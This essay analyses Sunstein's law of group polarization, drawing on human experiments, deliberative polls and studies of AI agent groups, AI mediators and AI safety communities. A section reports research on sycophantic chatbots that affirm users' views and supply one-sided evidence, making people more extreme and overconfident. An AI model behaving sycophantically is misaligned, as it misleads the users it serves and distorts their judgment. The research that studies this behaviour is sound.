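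Sunstein's defence also tends to merge enclaves of people who share an opinion with enclaves of people who share a low status. The women in Beijing, for example, might have disagreed about a great deal. In *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality* (2009), Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond defended enclaves for disempowered people and proposed including them in organised civic forums. They presented case-study evidence that participants in such enclaves could consider a range of views without polarizing. This supports the idea that an enclave of people with little power need not be an echo chamber, though case studies cannot show how the same people would have fared in mixed groups.

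Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund (2017), in *Talking with like-minded people*, made that comparison with 207 Finns randomly assigned to discuss immigration in like-minded or mixed groups. Less-resourced participants felt a greater sense of equality in the like-minded groups, but better-resourced participants were more active in both kinds of group. This gives Sunstein and Karpowitz some support, although participation remained unequal and the like-minded groups shared an opinion rather than a social position.

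### Choosing which views to include

Any plan to expose people to opposing views requires someone to choose the views, and Sunstein recognised that this is difficult. A group discussing affirmative action does not need to hear from a person who wants to restore slavery, because time is limited and some positions are too implausible or offensive to deserve any of it. But if organisers must judge the substance of an issue to decide who may speak, they seem to need the answer before the discussion begins, which would leave little reason to hold it.

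He replied that people can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing which is right. This works well for many ordinary decisions. A judge can decide what evidence a jury should hear without knowing whether the defendant is guilty, and a city council can invite supporters and opponents of a new road before deciding whether to build it.

The reply works less well when people disagree about which views are reasonable. Sunstein believed that group polarization had probably fuelled the antislavery movement, which many respectable people then regarded as fanatical. If those people had chosen the speakers for a balanced discussion, they might have left out the abolitionists. The people who choose the speakers may also be like-minded, and so wrongly treat views outside their own range of opinion as unreasonable.

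Reviewing *Going to Extremes*, Boyd Tonkin (2009) complained that Sunstein seemed to treat climate activists and climate-change deniers as equal and opposite extremists, and observed that truth does not always lie in the middle ground of the time. Sunstein does say plainly that extreme positions can be right. But a remedy that relies on balance needs a starting point for measuring it, and he tends to take his from mainstream American politics.

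Enclaves partly solve this problem. People whose views the organisers wrongly exclude can keep developing those views among themselves and press for admission later, as the abolitionists did. Sunstein's reply is therefore more convincing when combined with his defence of enclaves. Organisers can judge provisionally what is reasonable, as long as they cannot also stop excluded people from meeting on their own.

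### What the remedies are meant to change

Some of Sunstein's remedies change who belongs to a group. American statutes limited how many members of certain regulatory commissions could come from one party, and he argued that these limits would prevent all-Democratic or all-Republican commissions, which could drift to positions more extreme than their members' own views. He suggested politically mixed panels of judges for the same reason. As evidence, he cited a study by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller of a federal appeals court in Washington, at a time when judges had to accept a government agency's interpretation of the law if it was reasonable. When a panel's majority was likely to dislike an agency's policy on political grounds, mixed panels upheld the agency 62% of the time and single-party panels 33%.

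Mixed panels could be useful even if nobody on them is persuaded, since the possibility of an embarrassing dissent may restrain the majority. But mixing a panel does not remove the cause of polarization. A commission with three Democrats and two Republicans still leans one way, and Sunstein's law predicts that it will move further that way unless the minority's arguments are strong enough to stop it.

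In a legislature with two chambers, each may polarize as much as a single chamber would, but neither can pass a law without the other's consent. Sunstein quoted James Wilson, one of the American founders, who feared that a single chamber would be prone to "sudden and violent fits of despotism". A second chamber offers the most protection when its members differ from those of the first, because two chambers dominated by the same party may drift in the same direction. Sunstein also favoured giving distinct groups their own representatives, who would take views out of their enclave and bring opposing ones back.

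Other remedies change what people hear. In 2000, Sunstein looked back with some sympathy on the "fairness doctrine", which had required American broadcasters to cover public issues and give time to opposing views. Regulators abandoned it because it had often led stations to avoid controversy. For the internet, he discussed a publicly funded icon that would lead users to debates among people with different views. In *Going to Extremes*, he proposed an "architecture of serendipity", arrangements that expose people to views they did not choose to see. His model was the American rule that governments must keep streets and parks open for speech, which lets a protester outside a shop reach its customers, its owners and passers-by.

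CJR thought the book was strongest when it applied this idea to journalism. It is less certain whether such encounters reduce polarization. A person who glimpses a placard has not taken part in a discussion, and Sunstein acknowledged that people often hold their original views more firmly after hearing the other side. He still expected exposure to reduce misunderstanding, a more modest aim than changing minds.

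Sunstein also believed that companies and investors benefit from internal checks, and he hoped that simply knowing about group polarization would help protect people from it. Criminal law can act before a crime is committed, because it can punish the agreement to commit the crime as well as the crime itself. Sunstein defended this double penalty by arguing that conspirators make one another more dangerous.

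### Deliberative polls

The best evidence that arrangements matter comes from deliberative polls, the moderated discussions among diverse citizens that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In a British poll on crime, the share of participants who thought imprisoning more offenders was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%, and belief in stiffer sentences fell from 78% to 65%.

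Not all the results contradicted the law. Elsewhere, the share who wanted more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70% to 85%, as group polarization would predict. But support for making divorce harder to get rose from 36% to 57%, turning a minority view into a majority one. These figures describe the whole sample, so they test the law less directly than the small-group results in *Deliberative Distortions?*.

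Sunstein accepted that Fishkin's participants did not systematically polarize, and pointed to four differences from the usual experiments. The participants did not have to reach a group decision, they had a moderator, they held diverse views and they received balanced materials. He expected balanced materials to shrink large majorities towards an even split. That cannot be the whole explanation, because opinion on prison and on divorce moved past an even split. Deliberative polls combine all four features, so they cannot show which of them prevents polarization.

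### Two experiments in Finland

The 2012 Finnish experiment that Himmelroos and colleagues used isolated the effect of a group's composition. The researchers scored people's attitudes to immigration from 0 (most hostile) to 14 (most favourable), left out those near the middle, and randomly assigned the others to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only answered surveys. Both the like-minded and the mixed groups had a factual briefing, a moderator, and rules that asked people to give reasons and respect other opinions. The discussions lasted about four hours, including lunch.

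Opponents of immigration who talked only to one another became 0.67 points more favourable to it, although the law predicts that they should have become more hostile. Opponents in mixed groups became 1.8 points more favourable. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more favourable, as the law predicts, while those in mixed groups did not change.

The surprising result is less dramatic when compared with the control group. Opponents who had no discussion also became more favourable, by 0.49 points, so discussion in a like-minded group may account for only about 0.2 points of the change. Supporters in the control group became less favourable by 0.51 points. Regression to the mean is a likely reason for both shifts. When researchers select people for unusually high or low scores, some of those scores are extreme partly by chance, and those people tend to score closer to the average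 next time. Allowing for this, supporters in like-minded groups polarized more than their small change suggests.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the opponents did not polarize than that talking to one another made them tolerant. Three weeks later they were 1.1 points more favourable than at the start, but the researchers had no control figures for that date. Only five groups of opponents took part, and the most hostile people had been less likely to turn up. Nobody told participants that their group was like-minded, so they had little reason to form a shared identity of the kind that strengthens polarization.

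In *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) used only like-minded groups and varied how the discussions were run. In 2014, 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of the Swedish language in Finland for two hours, some in person and others by video. All received neutral factual information. The researchers randomly assigned about half to groups with discussion rules and an active facilitator, and the rest to groups with neither. Attitudes to Swedish again ran from 0 (most negative) to 14 (most positive).

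| Participants | Average before | Change with rules and facilitator | Change without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of Swedish | 4.15 | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| Supporters of Swedish | 10.2 | −0.03 | +0.37 |
| Both, as movement towards their own extreme | – | −0.16 | +0.31 |

Groups on both sides polarized only when they had no rules. The 0.47-point difference between the two conditions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), although the researchers used a one-sided test and treated members of the same group as independent. The difference is also small, about 3% of the scale. Even without rules, people moved only about 2% of the scale towards their own extreme, compared with roughly 9% in the Colorado experiment. The shift may have been smaller because participants received neutral information, or because the issue was less partisan.

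Because this study had no control group, regression to the mean could have hidden some polarization in both conditions. It should have affected both equally, so the comparison between them is still fair. Lindell and colleagues can therefore show that rules and a facilitator reduced polarization, but not that they eliminated it. The researchers did not try to separate the effect of the rules from that of the facilitator.

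These results are compatible with the claim in *Going to Extremes* that like-minded groups "usually" become more extreme when they talk, and the Finns who talked without rules behaved as Sunstein predicted. The results refute the law only if it means that such groups always become more extreme. The experiments also add an exception for discussions with rules and a facilitator, which an observer can check for before the discussion begins.

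These results also suggest a change of emphasis in Sunstein's advice. He put most weight on bringing opposing views into an enclave from outside, but the second experiment reduced polarization without adding any opponents to the discussion. Organisers of civic forums, political parties and companies could easily adopt similar rules. Terrorist leaders have no reason to do so, because they depend on silencing the doubts that a facilitator would encourage people to express.

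## The law applied to AI agents, chatbots and AI organisations

Sunstein developed his law to explain how people behave, and his recent work on AI has a different focus. In *Liberal AI* (2026) he discusses "choice engines", AI tools that could help people make better choices when they lack information or are prone to bias. Other researchers have studied polarization in groups of AI agents, in people whose chatbots agree with them, and in human groups that use AI to prepare for a discussion.

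### Do groups of AI agents polarize?

The most direct test is *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which is modelled on a classic polarization experiment by the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni. Four agents received starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the mean and median were both +1.5. The agents discussed a question until they agreed, with no set number of rounds, and then gave individual ratings. The researchers ran the experiment 24 times with varied instructions, using one of three language models in each run.

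The law predicts that the ratings would rise above +1.5. Instead, the average fell by 0.09 points, and in 21 of the 24 runs the final mean was between 1 and 2. The results varied enough that a true upward shift of about 0.15 points remains possible, but a much larger one is unlikely. The agents mostly compromised, as researchers had expected people to do before Stoner's experiment.

Liu and colleagues then tried to produce polarization by adding a sentence to every agent's instructions. Telling agents that they found unfamiliar arguments easier to agree with raised the average shift by 0.19 points, but not reliably. Agents told that they preferred to say what they really thought talked two and a half times as much but did not become more extreme. Only telling agents that they would rather not hold the group up had a clear effect on the shift, lowering it by 0.23 points. The researchers compared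 the final ratings with the ones they had assigned, not with ratings from agents that had never talked, so some of the movement may not have come from discussion.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared how models judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups. It tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, without assigning them opinions. The dilemmas included whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated the acceptability of the harmful act from 1 to 7, both alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself that talked for six rounds. In dilemmas about direct personal harm, the odds of a more accepting rating were about 80% higher in groups. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about indirect harm.

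This is a real group effect, but it may not be the one Sunstein described, because the researchers looked for movement towards acceptance whatever the model's starting position. Sunstein's law predicts that copies of a model that on its own considers an act mostly unacceptable will condemn it more strongly after talking. The mock juries' dollar awards raised a similar problem, since they rose even when they started small. Human groups also become more accepting of such sacrifices, which earlier research attributed to their paying more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found a different pattern in the AI groups, which gave less weight to moral rules in some cases and treated strangers and friends more impartially in others.

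A model's own tendencies can also determine where a group ends up. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) found that agents always came to agree with the statement they were discussing, even when they started in opposed camps. This happened with both positive and negative versions of the statement. Human groups divided in this way usually move towards the middle.

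An older experiment, Ohagi's *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), shows the same difficulty. Ohagi spread 100 agents evenly over five positions on whether AI should have human rights and let them talk for ten turns. With a weak preference for hearing from their own side, agents using GPT-4 converged on "absolutely must not give", although the group had started with no lean. With a stronger preference, they split into two camps that each moved to an extreme, as the law would predict for like-minded people. However, Ohagi had made agents more likely to hear from others who were further out on their own side, and had given the extreme positions more emotional reasons.

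### Long discussions among copies of one model

Researchers can make AI agents talk for as many rounds as they like, so it is easy to explore Sunstein's iterated polarization games with them. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents debated questions for twelve rounds. Of the groups that began with a disagreement, about 94–99% were unanimous by the last round, compared with about 36% when agents reflected instead of debating. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous adopted the majority's answer 73–83% of the time. Few agents were still changing their answers at the end.

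These groups stopped shifting their positions, but they are a weak test of Sunstein's idea. The agents were choosing between right and wrong answers, so a unanimous group could not become more extreme. Twelve rounds on one question are also more like one long meeting than a series of weekly meetings.

Copies of a model may agree even without a discussion. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, studied 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. Shao created an agent for each participant and gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The matching agent groups, which ran on a DeepSeek model, did so 85% of the time in chat mode and 96% of the time in reasoning mode.

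Shao also stopped the agents from reading one another's messages. In chat mode, agreement was 31% without the messages and 87% with them, so discussion explains most of the agreement in that mode. In reasoning mode, agreement was 91% without the messages and 100% with them, so those agents usually reached the same answer independently, though it was not always correct. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words, 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer.

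Copies of one model have learned the same arguments, and the argument-pool theory of human polarization predicts no shift when everyone in a group already knows the same ones. Different instructions, or chance differences in what each copy writes, may still introduce something new. Glaeser and Sunstein's explanation, that people mistake one source for many, fits more closely because an agent may treat the agreement of other copies as independent confirmation.

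Social comparison is harder to apply to AI because it depends on wanting to look good or feel bold. A model trained on human writing might imitate the behaviour without the motive, but the instructions Liu and colleagues tried did not reliably make agents more extreme.

### People and agreeable chatbots

Chatbots often agree too readily with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested its effects in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views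 and question another's, and gave it no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The later experiments added other political topics and newer models.

People who talked to agreeable chatbots became more extreme and more certain, while those who talked to disagreeable ones became less extreme and less certain. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased. The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. The facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

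The argument-pool theory would predict that result. The result fits less well with Robert Baron's finding that people became more extreme merely on learning that others agreed with them. Perhaps agreement from a chatbot influences people less than agreement from other people does.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how selective evidence can mislead even a careful reasoner. Someone trying to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers might suspect that all three must be even, when the true rule allows any increasing sequence. Only about one in eight random increasing sequences consists entirely of even numbers. If the person believes the examples are random, each all-even example should make the "even" rule about eight times more likely relative to the true one. Two such examples would turn equal odds into odds of about 64 to 1. But if a chatbot chose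 the examples to match the person's guess, they provide no evidence for it.

In the accompanying experiment, people who used an ordinary GPT chatbot became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds. A chatbot that the researchers had told to supply confirming evidence had much the same effect. People who received random sequences, by contrast, saw examples that contradicted their guesses.

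These experiments help to explain why one-sided information makes people more extreme, but they do not test the law. A person and a chatbot are not a deliberating group, because they do not start from a shared lean. Only the person has a prior view that the conversation can change, and the researchers' instructions to the chatbot largely determine which way that view moves. A chatbot could still influence a real group if members bring what the chatbot tells them into their discussions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that when politically similar people use AI to write replies to one another, the replies amplify the views they already share.

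### AI mediators and like-minded groups

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one language model drafts statements that a group might accept, and another predicts how strongly its members would endorse them. The members criticise a draft, and the system revises it. More than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

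*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that groups using the machine converged towards a common position, and describes this as less polarization. But groups that polarize in Sunstein's sense also converge, so testing his law would require knowing whether the common position was more extreme than the group's starting median.

Studies of convergence also need a comparison group of people who did not talk. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses two large online deliberative polls covering 32 countries. People who only answered surveys consistently converged, while those who took part in discussions converged on some issues and moved apart on others.

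Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, although their AI did not take part in the discussion. They randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes answering an AI's neutral questions about a policy, reflecting on the policy in writing or watching an unrelated video. Groups of three then discussed the policy by text. In 303 groups, members held opposing views beforehand, and in the other 88 they did not. The researchers measured how far each person's view was from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3.

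| Activity before the discussion | Change during discussion, one-sided groups | Change during discussion, two-sided groups |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an AI's questions | +0.24 | +0.06 |
| Reflecting in writing | +0.35 | −0.04 |
| Watching an unrelated video | +0.36 | +0.09 |
| All three | +0.32 | +0.04 |

The one-sided groups became more extreme in all three conditions, as the law predicts, and the two-sided groups barely moved. Extremity rose less among people who had talked to the AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. AI-guided reflection improved the quality of discussion in two-sided groups but made no clear difference in one-sided ones.

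The results also help make up for the Colorado experiment's lack of a control group. Members of one-sided groups who had watched the video became about 0.02 points more extreme before they talked and 0.36 points more extreme during the discussion. The comparison between one-sided and two-sided groups is less reliable, because Li and colleagues did not assign people to them at random. They had wanted both sides in every group, but opinion among their recruits was too lopsided on two of the three policies. They adjusted for the policy and people's starting views.

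A neutral AI that prepares people for a discussion therefore does not seem to prevent polarization among the like-minded. An AI that enforced rules during the discussion, as the human facilitators did in the second Finnish experiment, might do better. AI could also supply the disagreement that a like-minded group lacks. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which cites the Colorado experiment, uses language models to voice perspectives that nobody in a group holds. This follows Sunstein's advice to bring outside views into an enclave, and raises the same question of who decides which views should be heard.

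Some successors to the Habermas Machine have goals other than simple agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a mediator could state where a group agrees and where it still disagrees. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* looks for voting rules that would guarantee minorities some influence over the final statement. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, since existing mediators require participants to spend time reading and writing. If those representatives behaved like Shao's agents, they would agree far more often than the people they represent.

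### AI laboratories, safety researchers and their critics

Sunstein's argument about enclaves applies equally to laboratory staff who expect great benefits from AI, researchers who fear catastrophe and critics who think both groups exaggerate. If the members of any of these groups talk mainly to one another, they should become more extreme. Several writers have described such groups as insular or divided but have not tested whether discussion is the cause.

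Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that until recently most academics dismissed research on AI alignment as a fringe concern. One researcher compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Rejection by outsiders can create an enclave of the kind Sunstein defended. The writer Jasmine Sun has studied the culture of AI laboratories from the inside. Qureshi writes in his introduction to an interview with her that almost every AI researcher gave the same answer when asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old.

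Shared opinions are weak evidence of polarization. People who already believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to take jobs building it or making it safe, and colleagues may also agree because they have seen the same evidence. People in these jobs are also less uniform in their views than they can appear. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected.

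The enclave argument also depends on how isolated a group is. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe a dispute over a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Researchers concerned with AI ethics objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues call AI ethics and AI safety overlapping communities, and their members clearly hear from one another. This contact may limit polarization, as it seems to have done in the two-sided groups that Li and colleagues studied, although a public dispute is very different from a small-group discussion.

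None of these works compares people's views before and after a discussion, so they cannot separate the effects of discussion from those of recruitment or shared information. A laboratory, a safety organisation or a group of critics could begin to separate these effects by having some members rate questions anonymously before and after a meeting, as the Colorado researchers did, and having others rate the same questions twice without meeting.
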